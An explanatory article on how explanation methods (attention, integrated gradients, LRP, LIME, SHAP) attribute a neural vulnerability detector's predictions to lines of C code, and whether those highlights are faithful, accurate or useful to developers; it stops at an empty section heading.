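# Tracing a Neural Code Model's Predictions to Lines of Code, and Whether Developers Can Trust Them

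## What does it mean to explain a code model's prediction by pointing to lines?

Vulnerability detection is the search for mistakes in software that an attacker could exploit. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks, called detectors, to do part of this search. A detector reads a piece of source code, usually a single function, and returns the probability that the code is vulnerable. Related models predict ordinary bugs or slow code. When the probability is high enough, the developer sees an alert. The alert doesn't include a reason, so researchers have also developed explainers, which score each part of the code by its share of responsibility for the prediction and highlight the lines with the highest scores. The set of scores is called an attribution.

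Take a small C function that stores a user's name:

```c
1  void save_name(struct user *u, const char *name) {
2      char buf[16] = {0};
3      strcpy(buf, name);
4      memcpy(u->name, buf, sizeof buf);
5  }
```

The array on line 2 has room for 16 bytes. On line 3, `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that ends the string, without checking whether they fit. A name of 16 or more characters runs past the end of the array and overwrites the memory next to it, a classic vulnerability called a buffer overflow. Line 4 copies exactly 16 bytes into a field in the user record. We assume that field is also 16 bytes long, so line 4 is safe.

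Suppose a detector gives this function a probability of 0.93. The developer will want to know which line is the problem. Checking five lines takes a few seconds, but real code is longer, and few of its lines are defective. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (Wattanakriengkrai, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2022) found that as little as 1% to 3% of a file's lines are defective.

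Most vulnerability detectors in the research literature don't point to lines. *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 87 highly cited papers on learned vulnerability detection. In 86% of them the model outputs only a yes or no, and in 63% it takes in one function and classifies the whole function. Only four papers use a model that takes in a function and outputs lines. Highlighting is supposed to provide this missing detail. But if line 3 is highlighted, a developer could take that to mean that the fault is on line 3 or that the model based its verdict on line 3, and these are very different claims.

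### How a detector arrives at one number

A network computes with numbers, so the first step is to convert the code into numbers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, symbols or fragments. The usual method starts from single characters and merges pairs that often occur together, so frequent names become single tokens while rare ones remain in fragments. For example, `strcpy(buf, name);` might become `str`, `cpy`, `(`, `buf` and so on. The tokenizer then gives each token a number from a fixed vocabulary.

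Many of the detectors in explanation studies start from CodeBERT, a network with 125 million parameters. In *CodeBERT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained it on GitHub functions written in Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go, partly by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the network restore them. This training data didn't include C, but most vulnerability datasets consist of C and C++, so a detector built on CodeBERT has to learn most of its C from the vulnerability data.

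CodeBERT computes a vector for every token, and each vector depends on all the other tokens in the input. A special marker at the front of the sequence gets a vector too, which serves as a summary of the whole. To make a detector, researchers typically attach a small classifier to this summary and continue the training on functions with the labels "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". This second round of training is fine-tuning. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, write the finished detector as

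ŷ = f(φ(z); θ)

where z is the source code of the function, φ the conversion into numbers, θ the parameters that the network has learned, and ŷ the predicted label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for benign.

The formula does not refer to individual lines. During fine-tuning, the network gets one label per function, and learning any pattern that predicts the label lowers its error, even if the pattern is unrelated to the fault. If functions that call `memcpy` are vulnerable more often in the training data, the network can lower its error by using the presence of `memcpy` to predict vulnerability. This is a spurious correlation, and a detector that depends on one can still score well on test data with the same bias.

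The input also has a maximum length. Pintore and colleagues gave their detectors at most 510 tokens of code, and 426 of the roughly one thousand vulnerable functions in their test were longer than that. Code past the limit could not affect the prediction, so an accurate explanation could not point to it, even if it contained the vulnerability.

Other detectors convert the function into a graph before passing it to the network. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) starts from the abstract syntax tree, a parser's breakdown of the code into statements, expressions and single symbols. It adds edges for control flow (which statement can run after which), data flow (where the program last read or wrote a variable) and the order of the text. In the example, data-flow edges connect the `buf` that line 3 fills to the `buf` that line 4 reads. A network given a flat sequence of tokens has to infer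 that connection. Each node starts with its own vector, the nodes pass information to their neighbours for six rounds, and a final stage combines the results into one probability for the function. Many later detectors use a code property graph, which combines the syntax tree with control and data dependencies. An explainer for a graph-based model picks out nodes or edges, which still have to be mapped back to lines.

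### Where the labels come from

Three datasets recur in this research.

BigVul holds C and C++ functions from 348 open-source projects. Its builders found them through the public CVE database, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Pintore and colleagues' version has 188,636 functions, 10,900 of them vulnerable. Of the benchmarks that Ristea and colleagues found to be the most widely used, only BigVul has labels for lines as well as functions, so much line-level evaluation uses it.

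Devign is both a model and a dataset. To build the dataset, Zhou and colleagues searched four large C projects for commits (recorded changes to the code) with security-related messages, and four security researchers spent 600 hours sorting these by hand into vulnerability fixes and other changes. Later studies use the public part, which covers two of the projects, QEMU and FFmpeg. It has 27,318 functions, of which 12,460 are labeled vulnerable, a far higher share than in real software.

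PrimeVul is a later attempt at a cleaner dataset. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) merged BigVul with three other collections and removed the duplicates. They labeled a function vulnerable only if a security fix changed only that function, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. That left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions. They also split the data by date, so that a model trains on older code and is tested on newer code.

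All three datasets get their labels from repairs. Suppose a programmer fixes the example by replacing line 3 with a copy that stops after 15 characters. BigVul and similar collections would label the function vulnerable before the commit and benign after it. Line 3 would be labelled because the commit removed it. This method is easy to apply to thousands of commits, but the labels are sometimes wrong because a programmer may tidy harmless lines in the same commit, or add a missing check without deleting anything.

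### Four questions about one highlighted line

When an explainer highlights a line, people ask four questions about the highlight, often without noticing when they switch from one to another.

| Property | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Did the model rely on this line? | The model's computation |
| Localization accuracy | Is the fault on this line? | The labelled lines, or an expert's reading of the code |
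| Plausibility | Does the highlight look right? | A person's impression |
| Usefulness | Does it help someone decide well? | Decisions people make with it and without it |

Two terms for judging explanations come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They gave the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its output will tend to be convincing because its training text was, but it isn't guaranteed to match what the model did. They warned that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they added that an explanation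 can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

Faithfulness also differs from localization accuracy. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes describing how a model decided from giving the correct grounds for the task. Most definitions of faithfulness are informal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a checkable one, in which the scores must predict what happens when the input is altered in ways that the model was trained on.

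Suppose the detector flagged the five-line example because of the `memcpy` on line 4, having learned the spurious correlation described above. An explainer that highlights line 4 correctly identifies the reason for the alert, but that line is harmless. The developer sees that it copies 16 bytes into a 16-byte field and dismisses the alert, missing the overflow on line 3. The explainer is not at fault, because it accurately reported the detector's bad reason.

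If the same detector is paired with a different explainer, one that highlights line 3 through some accident of its scoring, the highlight looks right, the fault is there, and the developer fixes the bug. Only faithfulness has failed, and that does no harm until the developer turns to the next function, which contains a `strcpy` and no `memcpy`. The developer now believes that this detector recognises unchecked string copies, and will take the absence of an alert as a sign that the function is safe.

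A highlight can also pass the first three tests and still not help the developer. Suppose the detector relies on `strcpy`, the explainer correctly marks line 3, and `name` comes unchecked from the network, so the danger is real. Any C programmer would find the highlight reasonable. But whether line 3 can do harm depends on what the callers pass in, and the callers are outside the function. A developer who wrongly assumes that the callers limit the length of `name` will dismiss the alert. This situation is common. Ristea and colleagues cite an expert review of function-level datasets which found that vulnerabilities overwhelmingly depend on context, most often on argument values or on the behaviour of functions outside the sample.

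Conversely, a faithful highlight can be useful because it looks unconvincing. Suppose a developer repairs line 3, but the detector still reacts to `memcpy` and raises the same alert. The function no longer has any fault to locate, and a faithful highlight on line 4 lets the developer see that the alert is unfounded and move on. A more plausible highlight, on the new string copy, might have wasted an hour of the developer's time.

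Which lines are useful to point to also depends on who is asking. Jacovi and Goldberg list several purposes people use explanations for, including checking someone's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. A developer resolving an alert wants to find the fault, but an engineer who maintains the detector would much rather see line 4, because it reveals a tendency in the detector that needs correcting.

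Pintore and colleagues describe a real function from BigVul that resembles the first of these cases. Its labelled line is a `strcpy` that can overflow. A CodeBERT detector fine-tuned on Devign correctly predicted that the function was vulnerable, but the high scores went to other lines, including a `memcpy` four lines below. The researchers suggest that the detector may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability, since 766 of the 10,018 vulnerable functions in the Devign data contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`.

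That is a reasonable guess, but the counts cannot confirm it. They cover only vulnerable functions, and `memcpy` would be a helpful cue only if it were less common in benign ones. The scores here also came from the network's attention weights, which Pintore and colleagues themselves say are often unreliable as explanations. The model may have relied on `memcpy`, or it may have relied on something else and the attention weights were misleading. A mismatch between highlighted and labelled lines can come from the detector, the explainer or the labels, and we cannot tell which from the mismatch alone.

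### Explaining a detector, or training one to name lines

The explanations discussed so far are post hoc, meaning that a separate method examines a finished detector. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) builds a function-level detector on CodeBERT and ranks the lines by the attention weights in the network's first layer. For ordinary defects, Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues applied a model-agnostic explainer to a predictor of defective files. *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025) describes a module that runs after a graph detector has made its prediction and scores the nodes and edges of the code property graph. None of these methods needs line labels for training, which is a practical advantage because such labels are scarce.

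The alternative is to train a model on labelled lines so that it identifies lines directly. Bugsplorer, the system in *Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers* (2023), represents code at two levels, tokens and lines, and learns to predict which lines are defective. The task is hard partly because only about 3% of the lines in a codebase are defective, by that paper's estimate.

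A trained localizer and a post hoc explainer can highlight the same line, but the highlights mean different things. The localizer's line is a prediction, like the verdict on a function, and the obvious way to check it is against labelled lines. It doesn't show why the localizer chose that line, and finding that out would require running an explainer on the localizer. The explainer's line is a claim about what the detector relied on, so a correct explanation can highlight a harmless line and an incorrect one can highlight the fault.

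LineVul's line scores are an attribution, but Fu and Tantithamthavorn presented them as line-level predictions and judged them by how well they found the labelled lines. They reported top-10 accuracy, the share of vulnerable functions with a labelled line among the ten highest-ranked, that was 12% to 25% higher than the baselines'. This is evidence about localization rather than faithfulness, because an unfaithful explainer could achieve the same result and a perfectly faithful explainer attached to a bad detector would do worse.

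Neither approach works well when the fault is something missing from the code. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives an example from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The code sizes its output to fit one input, then runs an operation on two inputs, with no visible check that the two are compatible. Highlighting can mark the related lines but not the absent check, and a reader has to connect several places to see the problem. The paper's detector, VulnLens, which uses written security explanations alongside the code, flagged the function. A version trained on code alone missed it, as did the large language models GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is only one case, but a sentence may explain this kind of fault better than a highlight does.

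Most attribution studies of code detectors have worked with small fine-tuned classifiers. Pintore and colleagues, for example, tested CodeBERT, LineVul (which is built on CodeBERT) and CodeT5-Small (about 60 million parameters). Current tools increasingly use large language models, often as agents that read whole repositories and run other programs. In Ristea and colleagues' survey, language models make up 23% of the approaches overall and 46% of those in papers from 2024 and 2025. The systems in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had to find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. The code contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, and the systems also found 18 that nobody had planted.

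Results on the small classifiers may not apply to the strongest models. Many attributions are computed from attention weights or gradients, which are available only to someone with access to the model's internals, and the companies behind the strongest models keep those closed. A developer using such a model usually gets a written explanation instead. The explanation may name line 3 and describe the overflow correctly even if the model did not rely on line 3 to make its prediction.

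## How are scores for tokens computed and turned into scores for lines?

Most explainers for code models first score each token for its part in the prediction, then combine the scores of the tokens on each line. There are half a dozen common methods for scoring tokens, and they can give different scores for the same prediction by the same model. Some of the difference is approximation error, but much of it arises because the methods define a token's responsibility for a prediction differently. Two toy detectors, small enough to work out by hand, illustrate this.

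Each toy detector has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which stand for two fragments of code. An input is 1 if its fragment is present and 0 if absent. Both fragments are present in the function being examined.

The AND detector computes f = x₁·x₂, which is 1 only when both fragments are present. In the `save_name` example, x₁ could be the 16-byte array on line 2 and x₂ the unchecked copy on line 3, since the overflow occurs only with both. The OR detector computes f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, which is 1 when at least one fragment is present. For this detector, x₁ and x₂ could be two unchecked copies in different places, each enough to raise the alert.

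The simplest test is to delete one fragment and run the detector again. With the AND detector, deleting any one fragment lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each fragment scores 1. With the OR detector, the output stays at 1, so each fragment scores 0.

### Attention weights

CodeBERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens, and the weights are called attention. The layer computes three vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value, and compares queries with keys:

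A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K hold the queries and keys of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each row of the result into positive numbers that add up to 1. The entry A[j, i] is the weight that token j gives to token i when it collects values. CodeBERT has 12 layers, and each layer has 12 of these matrices, called heads. To score token i, an attention-based explainer adds up the weight that the token receives:

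rᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ[j, i]

Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so summing the attention that a token gives out would produce the same score for every token, 12 in a layer with 12 heads. The formula that Pintore and colleagues print sums in this direction, but their scores differ between tokens, so their code presumably sums the attention that each token receives.

An explainer with access to the network's internals can get attention scores from one forward pass (one ordinary run of the model), because the network computes the attention weights anyway.

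However, attention weights are only loosely connected to the verdict. The classifier that decides between "vulnerable" and "benign" comes after the last layer, so swapping its two labels would flip every verdict but leave every attention weight unchanged. The weights are also never negative, so they can't mark a line as evidence that the function is safe. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that attention also leaves out the model's other components, such as the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have located much of a language model's factual knowledge. Attention rollout, a refinement that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers together, leaves out these components too.

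### Gradients at one point and along a path

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when input xᵢ changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the input's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is the coefficient times the value, which is exactly what the input adds to the output. A token such as `strcpy` can't be changed by a small amount, so the explainer uses the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input. CodeBERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, and the explainer multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, the same operation training uses to compute gradients, and it requires access to the model's parameters.

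For the AND detector, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1. Both fragments therefore score 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1. For the OR detector, the gradient is 1 − x₂, which is 0, so both fragments score 0. Single deletion gave the same scores.

The zeros come from a general weakness of using gradients as scores. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

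Their remedy is integrated gradients, which measures the gradient all the way along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline stands for the absence of information, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Both toy detectors have the baseline (0, 0), so the line passes through the points (α, α). For the AND detector, the gradient with respect to x₁ is α, which averages 0.5 over the path. For the OR detector, it is 1 − α, which also averages 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore gives both inputs a score of 0.5 for each detector.

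The scores now add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness. If a detector returns 0.93 for `save_name` and 0.08 for the baseline, the token scores must add up to 0.85.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. For the AND detector, ten evenly spaced points, starting one step from the baseline, give each fragment a score of 0.55, for a total of 1.10 instead of 1. With 20 points, the total is 1.05. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is too far from the correct value.

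The choice of baseline is harder to check. For images, a black picture is a natural choice, but code has no obvious equivalent. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero vector for every token, which corresponds to no real token. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In their translation example, they left the start and end markers in place. Pintore and colleagues mention a baseline of padding tokens, the filler that brings short inputs up to the standard length.

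The scores can change with the baseline. If the AND detector's baseline is (1, 0) instead of the empty input, it represents a function that has the array but not the copy. Then x₂ scores 1 and x₁ scores 0, because only x₂ changes. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first explains why the function raises an alert when an empty input doesn't, while the second explains why it raises an alert when the same function without the copy wouldn't. A developer who sees only the highlighting can't tell which baseline was used.

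### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. The amount that reaches a neuron is its relevance. The basic rule divides the relevance Rⱼ of neuron j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + ε)] · Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from i to j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, the inputs receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what ε and any constant terms absorb, so the token scores can be read as shares of the output.

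Transformers don't fit this rule well, because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, such as attention weights and values. AttnLRP, the method in Achtibat and colleagues' paper, adds rules for these operations:

- When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half of the relevance.
- At a softmax, input i gets xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where the R on the right are the relevances of the outputs and sᵢ is the value of output i.
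- At a normalization layer, which rescales a vector, relevance passes through unchanged. The standard approximation would lose about 99% of it to a constant term.

An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. Both variants take about as much compute as a gradient, but they need access to every layer and a rule for every kind of operation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces the programming work by running LRP on the record of operations that machine-learning libraries already keep for computing gradients. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that existing versions for transformers ignore the part of the network that encodes each token's position, and so fail to preserve the total relevance.

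On the AND detector, the rule for products gives each fragment 0.5. On the OR detector, the scores depend on how the network computes the function. If it adds the three terms x₁, x₂ and −x₁·x₂, they receive relevances of 1, 1 and −1. The −1 is split equally between the two fragments, so each ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the network instead computes the same function as 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), the product is 0 when both fragments are present, so the constant 1 accounts for the whole output and both fragments get 0.

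*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a network that multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (2·3)·4, the LRP scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2·(3·4), they are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, deleting any one input removes the whole output of 24. So two detectors that agree on every possible code function could still produce different highlights under LRP. This can't happen with exact gradients or integrated gradients, which depend only on the mathematical function the network computes.

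It's also unclear which variant is better. AttnLRP did better in Achtibat and colleagues' tests, which remove tokens in order of their scores. But on sentiment classification with BERT, the network design behind CodeBERT, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP's scores agreed better with the effect of deleting tokens one at a time.

### Explaining a model from the outside

The remaining two methods run the detector on altered versions of the code and use only the probabilities it outputs, so they need no access to its internals.

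LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour near one input. In the version that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe, a program removes random parts of the input and records the output each time. Let z be a list of 1s and 0s that records which parts remain. LIME then looks for a linear model g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ that minimizes

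Σ_z π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The weight of an altered version, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), falls as its distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. The scores are the weights wᵢ, and the term Ω penalizes complicated explanations, for example by allowing no more than ten of the wᵢ to be nonzero.

The toy detectors have four versions: both fragments present, either one alone, or neither. If all four count equally, the best fit gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both detectors. As σ shrinks, the version with neither fragment counts for less, and the scores move toward 1 and 1 for the AND detector and toward 0 and 0 for the OR detector. LIME can therefore match either single deletion or integrated gradients, depending on σ, which most readers of the explanation never see.

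The parts can be words, tokens or whole lines. In Ribeiro and colleagues' version for text, a part is a word, and removing it removes every occurrence. The word `buf` appears on three lines of `save_name`, so it would get a single score for all three. Using whole lines as parts avoids this problem, and the scores need no aggregation. Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues used LIME to find defective lines. The model they used counted the tokens in a file and ignored their order, so scores for words suited it better than they would suit a transformer.

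LIME's running time depends on the number of altered versions. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 versions to explain a prediction from a model made of decision trees, and this took under three seconds on a laptop, while an explanation for an image network took about ten minutes in 2016. Hardware is faster now, but the detector still has to run thousands of times for each alert. LIME generates the versions at random, so a second run may give different scores, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines. If the detector's behaviour is far from linear even close to the input, no choice of weights will describe it well, although a large remaining error is a sign of this.

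SHAP takes its scores from game theory. Imagine a team whose members join one at a time, with each credited for the change in the team's result on joining. A member's Shapley value is the average credit over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this to parts of an input:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

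The sum runs over every set S of parts that excludes part i, n is the number of parts, and f(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present. In the AND detector, the first fragment added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each fragment comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5. In the OR detector, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each again scores 0.5.

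Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and a base value. A part that is missing from the input must score 0. And if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall. These conditions don't specify how to represent a missing part, and a detector can't process code with gaps in it. SHAP replaces missing parts with values from other examples and averages the resulting outputs, usually assuming that the parts are independent of each other, which isn't true of code. Replacing `strcpy` with a token from some other function will often break the syntax, and the detector was probably never trained on such code.

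Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of parts. The five lines of `save_name` have only 32 subsets, but a function with 510 tokens has more than 10¹⁵³. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights derived from Shapley theory. For five lines, a version that keeps one or four lines gets a weight of 0.2, while a version that keeps two or three gets about 0.07. Kernel SHAP was still too slow for Achtibat and colleagues to run on large language models. Faster approximations, such as GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP, use the model's internals.

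Integrated gradients also comes from the theory of sharing costs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that it is the Aumann–Shapley method applied to neural networks. It agrees with the ordinary Shapley value on both toy detectors, but the two can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective."

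### Two fragments that work together, or replace each other

The table gives the scores for each fragment in the toy detectors, along with what each method needs.

| Method | AND | OR | Access | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 1 | 0 | Outputs | One run per part |
| Attention weights | – | – | Internals | One forward pass |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | Internals | One forward and one backward pass |
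| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | Internals | Usually 20–300 forward and backward passes |
| LRP, AttnLRP | 0.5 | 0.5 or 0 | Internals, with a rule for each operation | About one forward and one backward pass |
| LIME | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | Outputs | Often thousands of runs |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | Outputs | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer with sampling |

For the AND detector, scores of 1 and 1 mean that removing either fragment would clear the alert, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 mean that credit for the alert is split equally between them. Both sets of scores are correct, and either would probably lead a developer to the right two lines.

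The choice matters more with the OR detector. Scores of 0 and 0 correctly indicate that removing either fragment alone would change nothing. But a developer who sees two unchecked copies with no highlighting will naturally conclude that the detector ignored them, when they are the only reason for the alert. Integrated gradients and Shapley values prevent this mistake by highlighting both copies.

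They also have a limitation, because they give each fragment 0.5 whether the detector is an AND or an OR. Repairing one fragment clears the alert if the detector is an AND, but the developer has to repair both if it's an OR. In the OR case, repairing only one leaves the probability unchanged, although the scores might suggest it would drop by half. Deleting the fragments one at a time would distinguish the two cases, so the methods are more informative together than alone. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs. Bugs in code often depend on these interactions, as when an array's size causes a bug only because other code writes past the end of the array.

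### From tokens to lines

A line's score is usually the sum of its tokens' scores. This is simple, and for methods with completeness it has the advantage that the line scores still add up to the change in the output.

Summing also favours long lines. Suppose one line has twelve tokens that score 0.05 each, and another has three tokens that score 0.15 each. The sums are 0.60 and 0.45, so the longer line ranks higher, although each of its tokens matters only a third as much. Taking the mean reverses the order, with 0.05 for the long line and 0.15 for the short one. But with the mean, one important token in a long line barely raises the line's score, and the line scores no longer add up to a meaningful total.

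The bias is strongest for attention, because the scores are never negative and each additional token can only raise the total. If a network spread its attention evenly, the sum would rank lines purely by their number of tokens. That number depends partly on naming. Fu and Tantithamthavorn cite a function called `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, which their tokenizer splits into eight tokens. Mentioning it adds eight scores to a line's total, where a common name would add one. Formatting also matters, because a statement wrapped over three lines gets three smaller scores.

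When a method produces negative scores, a line's score also depends on whether the tokens' signed scores or their absolute values are added. For example, a line might have one token at +0.40 and another at −0.35. The signed sum is 0.05, which suggests that the line hardly matters. The absolute sum is 0.75, which would probably put the line near the top of the ranking. The signed sum is better for finding lines that pushed the detector toward "vulnerable," and the absolute sum is better for finding lines that influenced it in either direction. Pintore and colleagues tried both and got nearly the same agreement with the labelled lines on average, but the choice could still change which lines are highlighted in a single function.

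Researchers also have to decide which scores are high enough to count. *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski, 2025) added up the signed integrated gradients scores in each line and treated every line with a positive total as contributing to the prediction, so a line with 0.001 counts as much as a line with 0.6. Ranking the lines avoids a threshold, but some line always comes first, even when none stands out. Pintore and colleagues rescaled the line scores to lie between 0 and 1, which makes different methods comparable but removes the link to the size of the prediction.

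None of these choices helps with code past the model's input limit, which for CodeBERT is 512 tokens including the start and end markers. Lines past the limit get no scores, and a display that leaves them unmarked makes them look harmless. Al Debeyan and colleagues found that about 69% of the vulnerable lines in BigVul lie beyond this limit. Pintore and colleagues had to cut roughly 40% of vulnerable functions. The share of lines is probably higher because the longest functions hold many of the labelled lines. Newer models accept far more text, so this limit is mostly obsolete, but it affects much of the published evidence.

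### LineVul, the standard case

LineVul (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022), a CodeBERT-based vulnerability detector, combines most of these choices and became the usual baseline. When it flags a function, it adds up the attention scores for each token, splits the function at newline characters, adds up the token scores on each line, and ranks the lines from highest to lowest.

Accounts differ on which attention scores LineVul uses. Fu and Tantithamthavorn's text describes a sum over all 12 layers, whereas Pintore and colleagues state that LineVul uses only the first. The difference affects how to interpret the ranking, because the first layer's attention weights are computed from the tokens and their positions, before any information has passed between tokens.

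In 2022, LineVul reached an F-measure of 91% on BigVul, while the seven earlier methods it was compared with scored between 19% and 35%. The F-measure combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds. LineVul's precision was 97% and its recall was 86%. Al Debeyan and colleagues later reproduced LineVul's results almost exactly on the same data, but a version that Pintore and colleagues trained on Devign had an F-measure of only 11% on BigVul.

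LineVul's top-10 accuracy was 65%, counting only the vulnerable functions it had correctly flagged. Replacing attention with integrated gradients, plain gradients or one of three related methods lowered it to between 52% and 58%. Cppcheck, a conventional checker that applies fixed rules to C and C++ code, reached 15%. A developer going down LineVul's list would typically read one wrong line before the first labelled one, compared with three or four for the other attribution methods.

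The 65% is less impressive than it sounds. In a function with fewer than ten lines, any ranking puts every line in the top ten, so `save_name` would count as a success even if LineVul ranked the `strcpy` last. Of BigVul's 10,900 vulnerable functions, 1,840 are that short. A random ranking would often succeed on longer functions too. In the median vulnerable function, 7% of the lines are labelled. If a function has 100 lines and seven are labelled, ten lines picked at random will include at least one labelled line about 53% of the time.

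Fu and Tantithamthavorn also tested the top three and top five lines, where a method is less likely to succeed by chance, and attention still did best. Its lead over the other methods therefore seems real on this dataset, though some of it may be due to line length. Lone braces and very short statements have few tokens, so they rarely rank high when all the scores are positive, and most vulnerabilities are probably elsewhere. An explainer that ranked lines by their number of tokens would have the same advantage without using the model.

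## How are statements selected when the model reads code as a graph?

When a detector reads code as tokens, an explainer has to add up token scores before it can rank lines. A graph detector can treat each statement as one unit, so an explainer can select statements directly, along with the connections between them. Those connections matter for bugs that involve more than one line, such as the overflow in `save_name`. Graph detectors predate current large language models, but researchers still build them. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026), for example, presents a small one meant for practical use.

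### The example as a graph

The most common graph in this work is the program dependence graph. Each statement is a node, and an edge from one statement to another means that the second depends on the first. In a data dependence, the second statement uses a value that the first may have set. In a control dependence, the first statement determines whether the second runs. Line 1 of `save_name` represents the function's entry and its parameters, and the closing brace on line 5 has no node.

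| Edge | Dependence |
|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | Control: line 2 runs when the function is called |
| 1 → 3 | Control, and data through `name` |
| 1 → 4 | Control, and data through `u` |
| 2 → 3 | Data: line 3 writes into the array from line 2 |
| 2 → 4 | Data: zeros from line 2 may remain in `buf` |
| 3 → 4 | Data: line 4 reads what line 3 wrote |

Graph neural networks such as Devign update each node's vector in rounds:

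hᵢ′ = UPDATE(hᵢ, AGGREGATE({hⱼ : j is a neighbour of i}))

Here hᵢ is the vector of node i, and AGGREGATE can be as simple as a sum. In the first round, line 3's vector takes in information about the array from line 2. In the second round, line 4's vector takes in line 3's updated vector.

The graph comes from a program analyser, which can miss edges. Many studies use Joern, an open-source analyser, and *Representation Matters* (2026) warns that Joern's graphs don't resolve every pointer alias (a second name for the same memory). If line 3 wrote to the array through another pointer, the edge from line 3 to line 4 might be missing, and then no explainer could select it.

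### Learning which edges to keep

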